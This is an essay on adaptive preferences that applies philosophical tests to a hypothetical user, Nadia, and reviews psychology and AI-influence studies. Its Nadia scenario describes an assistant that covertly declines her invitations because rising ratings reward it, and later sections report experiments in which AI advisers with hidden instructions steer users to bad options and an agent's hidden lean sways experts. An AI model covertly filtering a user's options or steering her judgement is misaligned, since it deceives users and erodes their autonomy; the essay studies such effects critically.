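Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, objects that Elster condemns far too much. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and other people give up wanting to be basketball stars when they realise they won't be tall enough. They all drop a desire because they can't satisfy it. They don't plan to drop it and were never free to do otherwise, so they fail Elster's test, yet they are probably better off. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*,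 adds that most preferences form unconsciously, including the wish for food or sleep, and that only a very austere idea of autonomy would object to those. He also finds Elster's argument circular. Elster treats autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the irrational ways of forming desires, so he can't explain what is wrong with those ways by saying that they damage autonomy.

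One response is to look at the person's reasons instead of the process. Colburn reports that a 1992 article by the philosopher Luc Bovens uses reasons to distinguish sour grapes from character planning. In sour grapes, people change their ranking of a particular thing without rethinking what they value in things of that type. In character planning, they adjust their reasons as well. Suppose a woman fails to get a flat by the sea and decides that sea air is bad for her, but keeps booking seaside holidays. She has changed one ranking without changing her reasons. If she instead concludes that being near her friends matters more to her than a view, and starts choosing her holidays accordingly, she has changed her reasons too. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* also locates the fault in the reasons, arguing that some people make a peculiar error by changing the content of the reasons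 behind the new preference.

According to Colburn, the philosopher David Zimmerman complains that Bovens's focus on content leads him to ignore important kinds of adaptation. The complaint seems fair, since a thorough enough adaptation could change a person's reasons as well as their ranking, and the woman might stop liking the sea altogether without ever deciding to. Even the fox adapts differently in different versions of the fable, changing his tastes, his beliefs or the way he frames the situation, as Bovens (2021) points out in *Self-Management*.

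### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn agrees with Elster about the fox but thinks the verdict needs a better reason. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. A person decides for herself only if she is disposed to judge, on reflection, that some things are worth pursuing, and if her reflection is free of anything that makes the decision less hers. Most influences are acceptable, since nobody forms their values without any. Colburn objects to *covert influence*, where a person can't see the true explanation of her commitment, and where it would stop being the explanation if she could.

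He borrows his clearest case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learn about the adverts, they may still want it, but they can no longer explain the desire that way. They then either find their own reasons for eating ice cream or disown the desire, which becomes an unwelcome craving.

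The fox is in the same position as the audience, because he can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. A character planner, by contrast, can say exactly why she changed. Hunger also passes Colburn's test, because knowing what causes hunger doesn't stop those causes from producing it. The test seems to handle Nussbaum's examples as well. An adult can acknowledge that she gave up on opera because she wasn't good enough, and that explanation still holds once she knows it.

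The difficulty is that much of anyone's outlook might fail this test. A nurse who keeps the faith her parents raised her in would probably explain her belief by talking about God, and would not accept that her upbringing is the reason for it. Colburn would answer that a person's own reasons are normally part of the full explanation of her commitments, and that the trouble starts when they are irrelevant to it, as with someone whom a cult has brainwashed. This answer protects the nurse's faith if her reasons help explain it, but an assessor would have the awkward job of finding out whether they do. Colburn also concedes that he will not persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently or doesn't think it important.

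### Deprivation and injustice

Some people know exactly why they have stopped asking for more, and nothing about their situation is hidden. Jayamma, an Indian woman Nussbaum describes, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and didn't promote them. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did the housework. She knew this was how things were, saw no prospect of change, and didn't waste energy being upset. Nussbaum also talked to malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor.

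The economist Amartya Sen gives a more numerical example, which Nussbaum retells. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta found that 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows rated their health as ill or indifferent, although widows tended to be particularly short of food and health care. Sen's cases are broader than Elster's because they include people who never wanted the good in question, unlike Elster's fox, which jumped for the grapes. Sen and Williams write in their introduction that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or the experience to desire freedom.

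Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge a preference only by how it formed. To distinguish Jayamma from the would-be opera singer, we also need an account of what people have a right to expect, which Nussbaum supplies with a list of central human capabilities. She thinks it is deplorable when people adjust to going without one of these, but not when they adjust to going without wings. It also matters to her what people think, and the women in Andhra Pradesh were glad of the changes and wouldn't have chosen to go back.

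Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) keeps the link with a good life but rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences are irrational or lack autonomy. For her, a preference is adaptive when it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and the person might well change it after examining it and living in better conditions. Her account usefully warns of mistakes outsiders make. They assume that a choice among bad options shows what the person wants overall. They overlook trade-offs. For example, a woman who risks HIV to avoid angering her husband may be protecting her income and physical safety. Outsiders also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well. Khader therefore wants institutions to begin with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out what it means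 together with the people concerned, without overruling them.

Khader grants that people can hold such preferences rationally, and that in those cases institutions should change only the conditions. The philosopher who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks why she still calls the preferences adaptive when only people's options are bad. Khader could reply that the label directs help to the right place. That defence is practical, and perhaps sufficient. She admits that people who really don't want to flourish are hard cases for her.

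Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, makes the more serious charge that Nussbaum's account of adaptation relies on perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whatever they think about them. Nussbaum came to reject perfectionism as a basis for politics. According to Terlazzo, Khader's account relies on it openly. Such accounts can let people act on their own convictions, which Terlazzo calls *primary recognition respect*, but they can't treat people as authorities on their own good, which she calls *secondary recognition respect*. This is because a state that officially endorses a list of what makes a life human tells dissenting citizens that their most considered convictions are false.

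Her argument is strongest where two people want the same thing. One woman's family expected girls to go to school, but she comes to think it wrong for women to attend. If an adaptive preference requires deprivation, her view isn't one. Another woman reaches the same view having never had the chance of an education, so hers is adaptive. Even if she later gets the chance and still holds the view after thinking about it for ten years, it will count as adaptive, because the only way to lose an adaptive preference is to change it. This means that the woman who had the worse start can never become an authority on whether women should go to school.

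Nussbaum's defenders might answer that we all think other people are wrong about how to live, yet still respect them. Terlazzo accepts this for individuals but not for states, because states have obligations to all their citizens. That limits how far her charge applies to a company's assistant. Still, an assistant that every day corrects its user's idea of a good evening might damage the user's confidence in their own judgement more than a line in a constitution does.

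Terlazzo sketches an alternative in which adaptive preferences are those that people would be very unlikely to want to have if they reflected carefully in better circumstances. A list of goods then serves only to show where the obstacles to reflection might be. If someone has had the options, thought again and kept her preference, it counts as her own. But somebody still has to decide which circumstances are better, and that seems to require an objective account of the good. Terlazzo answers that the list has only instrumental value, since it makes no claim about the worth of what people finally choose. In her later work she requires that the alternatives be genuinely valuable, which makes the problem harder to avoid.

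### Making the best of a bad deal

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks Nussbaum misreads her own examples. Baber distinguishes desires, meaning felt cravings, from preferences, meaning dispositions to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. In her version of the fable, the fox stops craving the grapes but jumps for them as soon as they come within reach. He preferred them all along, and losing the craving only spared him some frustration. Baber compares this to her own diet. She no longer yearns for crusty bread and stinky cheese, and she heads for the vegetables at the supermarket, but she would eat the bread and cheese if she could do so without gaining weight.

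She then writes out the women's rankings. Jayamma would most like a better job. Failing that, she would rather do her present job without outrage than with it. The better job wasn't available, so she kept her present one and didn't feel outraged. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She ranked a home without beatings first, a home with beatings second and sleeping in the street last, and she believed that only the last two were open to her. When she learned that her family would take her back, she left. On this reading, the women of Andhra Pradesh had always preferred clean water, and the government programme taught them that they might get it.

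Baber treats surveys the same way. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She suspects that many of the women who agreed were reporting the local rules, and that education and the media show people that rules can be different. She accepts that preferences sometimes really change, but thinks this is rare. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, the hostages grew attached to the robbers, and one begged the prime minister by phone to let her leave with them. Unlike the fox, the hostages didn't take the chance to go free when they had it.

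*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* reaches a similar conclusion about a mother who can't feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the girl's only hope of survival. It argues that such forced trade-offs are not adaptive preferences, and reserves the term for psychological traits. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* argues against Baber. It points to women who still prefer subordination after gaining access to microfinance, which is supposed to empower them, and argues that neither Baber nor Nussbaum can explain these cases satisfactorily.

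Baber could reply that a loan doesn't supply all the relevant information, or that defying a husband still does a woman more harm than the loan does her good. Either might be true, but with replies like these available, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against her. The preferences she describes are idealised ones, which nobody can observe. She also declines to address Elster's worry. She values autonomy only as a means to satisfying preferences, and suggests that self-deception may be a better strategy than character planning because it takes less effort.

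Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) defends adaptation more directly, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner separates the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. For example, a man who loses his sight and comes to love the radio can look at how this happened and be glad of it, and it would be presumptuous to tell him he is mistaken.

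But the appraisal may have adapted too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband who doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If she appraises her reluctance, she will condemn it, although it may be the most independent thing about her. A defender of Bruckner could answer that every test relies on somebody's judgement, and that this one at least relies on the judgement of the person whose life it is.

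Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) takes scepticism further, arguing that when an adaptive preference is objectionable, something other than the adaptation makes it so. Nussbaum's examples support him. The child who gives up on flying and the labourer who gives up on fair pay have both adapted, so adaptation can't explain why only the labourer's case is objectionable. The concept could still be useful if Colburn is right that adaptation of the fox's kind is always covert. Even if the covertness is what makes it bad, knowing that a preference is adaptive in this way would tell us that the bad feature is present. Dorsey's point still matters in practice, because an assessor who reports that users' preferences have adapted to a product also needs to name what is wrong with the adaptation, such as deception or a lost opportunity.

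### The tests applied to Nadia

The table applies each test to the three versions of Nadia's year. In A, she asked for help to give up the cello. In B, the assistant declined invitations she never saw. In C, she saw the invitations and refused them.

| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did a causal process change her wants behind her back? | Acceptable. She planned the change. | Objectionable, though no frustration drove the change as it drove the fox's. | Acceptable. She knew that she was free to go. |
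| Bovens: did she rethink her reasons or only her ranking of the cello? | Facts insufficient. | Facts insufficient. | Probably acceptable, if her reasons fit the rest of what she values. |
| Colburn: would the explanation fail if she knew it? | Acceptable. She knows it. | Probably objectionable. It depends on whether she would have lost interest anyway, knowing about the refusals. | Acceptable, if the reasons she states really explain her refusals. |
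| Sen and Nussbaum: has she adjusted to lacking something she has a right to? | Acceptable. The injury was bad luck. | Facts insufficient. It depends on what she was entitled to decide for herself. | Acceptable. |
| Khader: is the preference at odds with basic flourishing? | Acceptable. | Acceptable, unless she has lost much more than the cello. | Acceptable. |
| Terlazzo: would she disown the preference after reflecting in better circumstances? | Probably acceptable, unless "better circumstances" include being uninjured. | Facts insufficient. She has had no chance to reconsider. | Probably acceptable. |
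| Bruckner: does she approve of the preference on her own appraisal? | Acceptable. | Facts insufficient. She doesn't know what there is to appraise. | Probably acceptable. |
| Baber: what would she choose with full information? | To play, if she were uninjured. She is making the best of it. | Facts insufficient. | Not to play, if she knew enough about what she was refusing. |

The table has no row for Dorsey because he offers no test of his own. He would presumably focus on the hidden refusals in version B rather than on the fact that Nadia adapted to them.

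Khader's account is among the most careful, but surprisingly it doesn't flag version B, the version most people would find troubling, because a life without a cello can be a good one. She designed the account for women without enough food or safety, and its threshold is so low that nearly everything an assistant does to a comfortable user will pass. An assessor who wants to catch version B needs a test of how the preference formed.

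Five of the eight verdicts on version B can't be settled without more facts. The developer could get some of them by showing Nadia the year's invitations and asking whether she would like to go to the next rehearsal. If she eagerly accepts, Baber would conclude that she preferred playing all along. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because she might really have changed, like the hostages in Stockholm, or she might be embarrassed to turn up after a year without practice.

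Version C is also less clearly acceptable than it looks. The facts include what Nadia saw and what she decided, but not what the assistant said to her in between. If it had spent the year telling her that she works hard and deserves a rest, she could give that as her reason every time, and it would be hard to tell whether the reason was her own or the assistant's.

### When an optimising system is the cause

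An influence can be covert without anyone intending it. Colburn's definition concerns what the person can know, and nobody manipulates the fox. Elster's classification of the alternatives is less helpful here. Version B isn't manipulation in his sense, because nobody deliberately set out to change what Nadia wants, and it isn't adaptation, because the cause lies outside her.

Elster discusses a similar case, in which rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little. He thinks the benefit doesn't explain the contentment, because the rulers can't produce that state of mind by aiming at it. The subjects are content with little because they would find constant frustration intolerable. With an assistant, however, the benefit can be part of the explanation, as in version B, where higher ratings kept the refusals going. A rising score can therefore help explain a change in someone's wants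 even if nobody planned or noticed it. Whether anybody intended the change still matters for deciding whom to blame.

Disclosure helps, but how much depends on what the developer discloses and when. Most people know that advertising works on them, but that doesn't tell them which of their wants came from an advert. A sentence in the terms of service saying that personalisation may influence preferences would be just as uninformative, and would leave version B as covert as before. If the assistant told Nadia each time it declined an invitation, she could object, or let it pass and make the decision partly her own. Telling her in December would put her in the same position as the cinema audience. She could look for her own reasons for not playing, or disown the change, but she would have lost a year of practice, and the other players might have found another cellist.

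A user can also consent to influence that she won't be able to follow. In a footnote, Colburn mentions a person who fails to change his own character and lets an expert in covert methods do it. This can still be character planning, because he knowingly decides to use those methods. Someone could similarly ask an assistant to put her off cigarettes by whatever means work. Nadia didn't give this kind of consent in January, since she asked for easy evenings and not for help to stop wanting the cello. Her instruction is closer to people restricting their own options, which Elster warns may end up shaping the preferences that led them to do so. If Nadia had also had other kinds of evenings, she might have tired of easy ones by March.

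Some influences work even when they aren't hidden. People know that convenience is habit-forming, for example, but they form the habits anyway. Disclosing such an influence can stop it from being covert without weakening it. Colburn's test then gives no ground for complaint, so any objection has to rest on something else, such as what the person loses.

This matters most for assistants that take nothing away. Suppose Nadia's assistant had forwarded every invitation to her and also filled her evenings with good food, well-chosen films and admiring conversation. Tests for deprivation would find none. Elster thought that adaptive preferences form more easily when a person has few options, but he added that one may suspect adaptation even when there are many, if the best option available is also the best the person can think of. Nadia's high ratings fit that description, though on their own they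 are only a reason to look further.

A surplus can plausibly change preferences in the way deprivation does. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people get used to pampering, and may be unusually discontented when the person who pampered them is gone. Similarly, a user who gets used to evenings without friction may judge everything else by that standard. For Nadia, a rehearsal involves a bus ride in the rain and a sulky viola player. She knows she is free to go, so she passes Elster's check for freedom, but going looks worse to her each month even though the rehearsals haven't changed.

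Elster's example of the farm worker suggests testing this by giving Nadia a month of ordinary evenings, without the films and the compliments, to see whether she starts wanting to play again. If she does, her preference had adapted to what the assistant was providing. If she doesn't, she may have learned something about herself, but Elster warns that addiction can also be irreversible, and by then she may have lost the skill that made playing enjoyable.

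## Check how far people's wants adjust to what is available

To judge how far Nadia's wants have adapted, we need some idea of how readily people's wants adapt in general. Psychologists and economists have studied this for decades, mostly without AI. Many of their experiments take less than an hour and concern art prints or speed limits rather than anyone's conception of the good, and some measure something other than wants.

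### Three ways for a rating to rise

Suppose Nadia rates her evenings out of 10. They offer plenty of rest (9 out of 10) and hardly any music (1 out of 10). In January she cares about the two equally, so her satisfaction is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, and she rates the evenings 5. In December she rates them 7, although they still offer the same amount of rest and music.

| | Weight on rest and music | How satisfied she feels | Her rating |
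|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% and 50% | 5 | 5 |
| December, if her desire changed | 75% and 25% | 7 | 7 |
| December, if her feeling changed | 50% and 50% | 7 | 7 |
| December, if her use of the scale changed | 50% and 50% | 5 | 7 |

If her desire changed, she cares less about music, and her rating is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. If only her feeling changed, she cares about music as much as ever but has got used to going without it. If only her use of the scale changed, she feels the same as she did in January. She used to reserve 10 for concert nights, and now that she has no concerts to compare with, she gives a so-so evening a 7.

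Only a changed desire is an adaptive preference. An assessor could test for one by offering Nadia a real rehearsal. If her desire hasn't changed, she should be as keen to go as she was in January. To check whether she is using the rating scale differently, the assessor could ask her in both months to read the same written description of a stranger's evening and rate how the stranger felt. If that rating also goes up, her use of the scale has probably changed.

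### Goals people have failed to reach

*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States. In most of them, people did a practice round of a cognitive test and received false feedback. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers told half the participants that they had come in the bottom 20% and the other half that they were in the top 20%. They then asked everyone how happy they would be, from 0 to 10, to finish in the top 10% on the real test.

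The people who thought they had done badly predicted that they would be less happy than the others predicted. The researchers then gave everybody a top score on the real test, and the two groups were equally happy, so the first group had misjudged how they would feel. That group had also said that the test had little to do with who they were, but they changed their view after doing well on it. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

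A lasting change in how people used the scale can't easily explain this, because both groups gave the same answers later in the experiment. But a forecast of happiness isn't a desire either, since someone may expect little joy from a prize and still want to win it.

### Outcomes people expect or can't avoid

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each questionnaire opened with an invented expert forecast, which ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Republicans and Democrats rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when the forecast made it look more likely, even if he belonged to the other party, although Democrats' ratings of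 a Bush victory rose only modestly. People with no party affiliation showed no such pattern.

A forecast of votes may also have swayed people by telling them what other voters thought. In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues therefore told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a large increase as less bad, and a large cut as better, when it seemed more likely. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings. In both experiments each person saw only one forecast, so the researchers compared groups and never observed anyone's view changing.

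Other experiments have found the opposite. In one from 1966, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Psychologists call this *reactance*. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) suggested that people accept a restriction if it is certain and resist it if they think they might avoid it.

In one experiment, 76 students read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those told the change was certain liked the lower limits more (a standardised effect of 0.26, where 0 means no difference), and those told it depended on a vote liked them less (−0.18, which narrowly missed statistical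 significance). Among frequent drivers the effects were 0.41 and −0.40, while people who seldom drove showed neither effect. Each group had only about 25 students, so the exact figures are unreliable.

In the second experiment, 258 US residents read about a ban on phoning while driving and said how important it was to them to be able to do so. This question comes closer to measuring desire. People who read that the ban was certain said phoning mattered less to them than people who read about the same ban in India did. Those who read that the ban had even a small chance of failing said phoning mattered more.

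Laurin later looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in three field studies published as *Inaugurating Rationalization*. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more positive about it than those surveyed the week before. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Americans thought better of Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his inauguration than they had beforehand, including people who had wanted someone else as president and thought he performed badly at the inauguration.

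The third study concerned smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Once the law was in force, smokers said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had reported in an earlier survey. Smokers who answered again just before the law took effect didn't revise their figures. The ban seems to have changed how smokers described their past smoking, but their answers don't show that they wanted to smoke in those places any less.

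Researchers often explain such findings by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of conflicting thoughts or actions, which people supposedly relieve by changing what they think. One classic test gets people to act against their beliefs and then measures their attitudes. Vaidis and colleagues repeated it with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the test provides robust evidence for the theory. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the same data and found a link between freedom and attitude change, but only when it measured freedom by how free people said they had felt instead of how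 free the experimenters had tried to make them feel.

Replications have also cast doubt on Kay's related work on why people defend the social system they live under. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* records that two preregistered experiments in Japan, published in 2026, did not find the effects that Kay and others reported in 2005. Neither repeated the election, tuition or driving experiments, so those results still stand, but they need large replications too.

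### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

In a standard experiment used since the 1950s, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank everything again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. For fifty years psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same shifts would appear even if nobody's preferences changed.

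Suppose 100 people all rank print X two places above print Y. Rankings are slightly random, so the gap will vary from person to person in the second ranking, but assume it still averages two places. When they have to choose a print, 75 take X and 25 take Y, which is about the usual proportion. Those who take X tend to like it much better, so assume they rank it three places above Y on average the second time. The other 25 must then rank X one place below Y on average, because (75 × 3 − 25 × 1)/100 = 2. By the standard calculation, the first group moved one place towards the print they chose and the second group moved three. The average movement is (75 × 1 + 25 × 3)/100 = 1.5 places, although nobody has changed their mind.

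Chen and Risen prove that this artefact appears whenever rankings and choices both reflect people's preferences but the rankings do so imperfectly. To measure it, they had eighty students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group and 1.75 in the second, whose members had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again. In another experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they picked. The average gain was 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 among those who chose after it. This difference of one place, about 0.38 of a standard deviation, narrowly missed statistical significance.

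Later researchers corrected the design and still found the effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. This means that a random person who had made the choice would show a larger shift in preference than a random person who hadn't roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% if choosing had no effect.

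Some experiments don't find this effect. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between two lotteries for real money, one of them plainly better, so that the choice revealed nothing about their tastes. People then chose between a new lottery and one of the original two, which some had just picked and others had just turned down. Over eight such decisions, people took the original lottery 6.05 times on average if they had picked it earlier and 6.02 times if they had turned it down. The analysis covered 586 people, enough to detect quite a small effect. But the first choices involved no trade-off, whereas most earlier research concerned hard choices between things with different merits. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no effect in an experiment that asked people to compare the items directly.

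Hard choices may change people's preferences by making them think. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, imagine somebody who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, mainly for their taste. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't settle it, so she considers her health and takes the orange. Afterwards she rates the orange higher because health is still on her mind. They accept that random noise causes some of the change in ratings, but they cite an analysis which found that ratings made after a choice contain more information about it than ratings made before, a difference that noise alone wouldn't produce. If they are right, part of what psychologists call preference change is ordinary deliberation, which few people would object to.

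### Years of disability or poverty

The evidence on adaptation over years comes mostly from household surveys that question the same people repeatedly. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Richard Lucas analysed 679 people in a German survey and 272 in a British one who had become disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who also used British data, estimated a larger recovery, of roughly 30% to 50% of the lost satisfaction, depending on the severity of the disability. In 2016 Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi reported on almost 54,000 people in Germany. Those who fell into poverty became less satisfied and stayed that way for as long as they were poor.

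These results are evidence against the idea that people will get used to anything, but they are limited evidence about wants, because the surveys measured satisfaction. A man who can no longer work may be fairly cheerful and still want his job back, or be miserable even though he no longer wants it. He may also be using the satisfaction scale differently if he now compares himself with people in hospital instead of his old colleagues.

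### Whether the wants come back

Freedom to revise depends partly on whether people want a thing again once they can have it. None of the studies above tested this directly by taking something away from people, waiting until they cared less about it, then making it available again to see whether they chose it.

The experiments on failure come closest, since people who had played down success enjoyed it fully when it arrived. But the researchers gave them that success, whereas in ordinary life they would have had to try again first. Scientific American notes that people who fear failure may miss the chance to do so. If Nadia is like these participants, she may wrongly predict in December that she wouldn't enjoy a rehearsal. She would learn more by going to one than by answering a questionnaire about it.

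Laurin and colleagues suggest that citizens may rationalise a regime while it seems permanent and turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. Their experiments are consistent with this, but they compared people who faced a ban that was certain to take effect with others who faced one that might not, and didn't follow anyone from the first situation to the second. The women of Andhra Pradesh may be a real example of such a change, unless Baber is right that they had wanted clean water all along.

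### What an assessor can take from this

People can come to think better of an arrangement simply because it is in place. So if users of an assistant that filters invitations object to the filtering less a month after launch, the filter may be no better than it was. An assessor who surveys users should also ask whether they think they can switch the filter off, because people who see it as permanent may play down what they are missing, and people who hope to get rid of it may exaggerate.

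Carrying the effect sizes over would be a mistake. The figure of 0.40 comes from experiments in which people typically chose between things they liked about equally, so it can't predict what fifty refusals in a year would do to Nadia in version C, where she saw every invitation. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* found signs that people value a food more each time they choose it and less each time they reject it. It is unknown whether such changes add up over months, or affect something as important to a person as music is to a keen cellist. An assessor also can't assume that people's strongest wants are the least likely to change. According to *Constructive Alignment*, choosing changes preferences most often when they are weak or uncertain, but the committed partisans and the frequent drivers adjusted most to what they expected.

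Version B resembles these experiments even less. The participants knew that they had failed, that a ban was coming or that they had turned something down, whereas Nadia doesn't know about the invitations. She might lose interest in the cello through lack of practice, or because nobody seems to ask her any more, but the experiments didn't test either possibility, or what happens to people who get more of what they like, as users of a very obliging assistant do. A developer who wants to rule out such effects, or an assessor who wants to allege them, needs evidence from people who use the assistant, including what they do when someone offers them something they have stopped asking for.

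## Measure what assistants do to users' judgements and values

An assistant might sway one of Nadia's decisions, such as whether to go to Thursday's rehearsal. It might change her beliefs about how well she plays. She might come to rely on it, asking it what to do before thinking about the matter herself. Or it might change her values, so that music still matters less to her a year later. Researchers can measure a swayed decision in about an hour, as the clearest experiments do. To detect a lasting change in values, they would have to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly over months.

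### Advisers with a hidden purpose

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make imaginary decisions with help from an AI adviser. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. The bad products included one that didn't exist, and the bad ways of handling a problem included blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the adviser.

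Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes three advisers. The first tried to help. The second had secret instructions to promote one of the bad options, with a promised reward of 100 points for getting the user to choose it, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same goal and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

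In the personal problems, people switched to a bad option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the second adviser and 12.8% after talking to the honest one. For purchases, the figures were about 60% with the second adviser and either 28% or 36% with the honest one (the paper's abstract and results section give different figures). Adding the tactics didn't reliably make the advice more effective. Most people found every adviser helpful. In the purchases, though, 13.2% of those who had the second adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, and 28.9% did so when the adviser used the tactics.

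The experiment measured stated preferences over one conversation and did not involve anyone's conception of the good. It also shows what an assistant can do when instructed to mislead, but Nadia's assistant had no such instructions. However, the points in the prompt resemble the ratings in version B because both reward an outcome whether or not it is good for the user.

The honest adviser's results also matter when planning a test, because more than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a bad option after a conversation with an adviser that was trying to help. A researcher who tested only the dishonest advisers would have blamed them for all the bad switches, though about half as many happened with the honest one.

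### Honest advice that leans one way

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent does the work and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* on 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each specialist used the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative that wanted to know whether to expand or close an advice service for its members.

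The analysis involved four choices with no right answer, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. One was whether to measure output per hectare or against operating costs, and another was whether to give every farm equal weight or give big producers more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which side the agent would favour, but the participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a hidden prompt instructed the agent to be honest, not alter the data, and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other one.

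Participants agreed with the agent 86% of the time across the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the alternative, so the coin flip that set the agent's position shifted their choices by 72 percentage points. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

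The agent had less success when it argued directly for expanding or closing the service, a lean that moved recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. If this holds up, the agent affected the conclusion mainly by influencing how people measured things. Similarly, an assistant that helped Nadia decide what counts as a good evening might affect her more than an assistant that told her to sell the cello.

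Afterwards, more than half the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That is surely right, but the 15% is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants had to justify their choices, and a good reason for measuring output per hectare is a fact about farming, so they didn't need to mention who suggested it.

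People also misreport influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students houses with altered asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly said they had relied on their professional judgement.

The analysts are a hard case for Colburn's test, which is whether the explanation of a commitment would still hold once the person knew it. An analyst who learned about the coin could still say that the agent's argument was good, but not that it was why she preferred this method to the other, because she would probably have accepted an equally good argument for the other method if the coin had landed differently.

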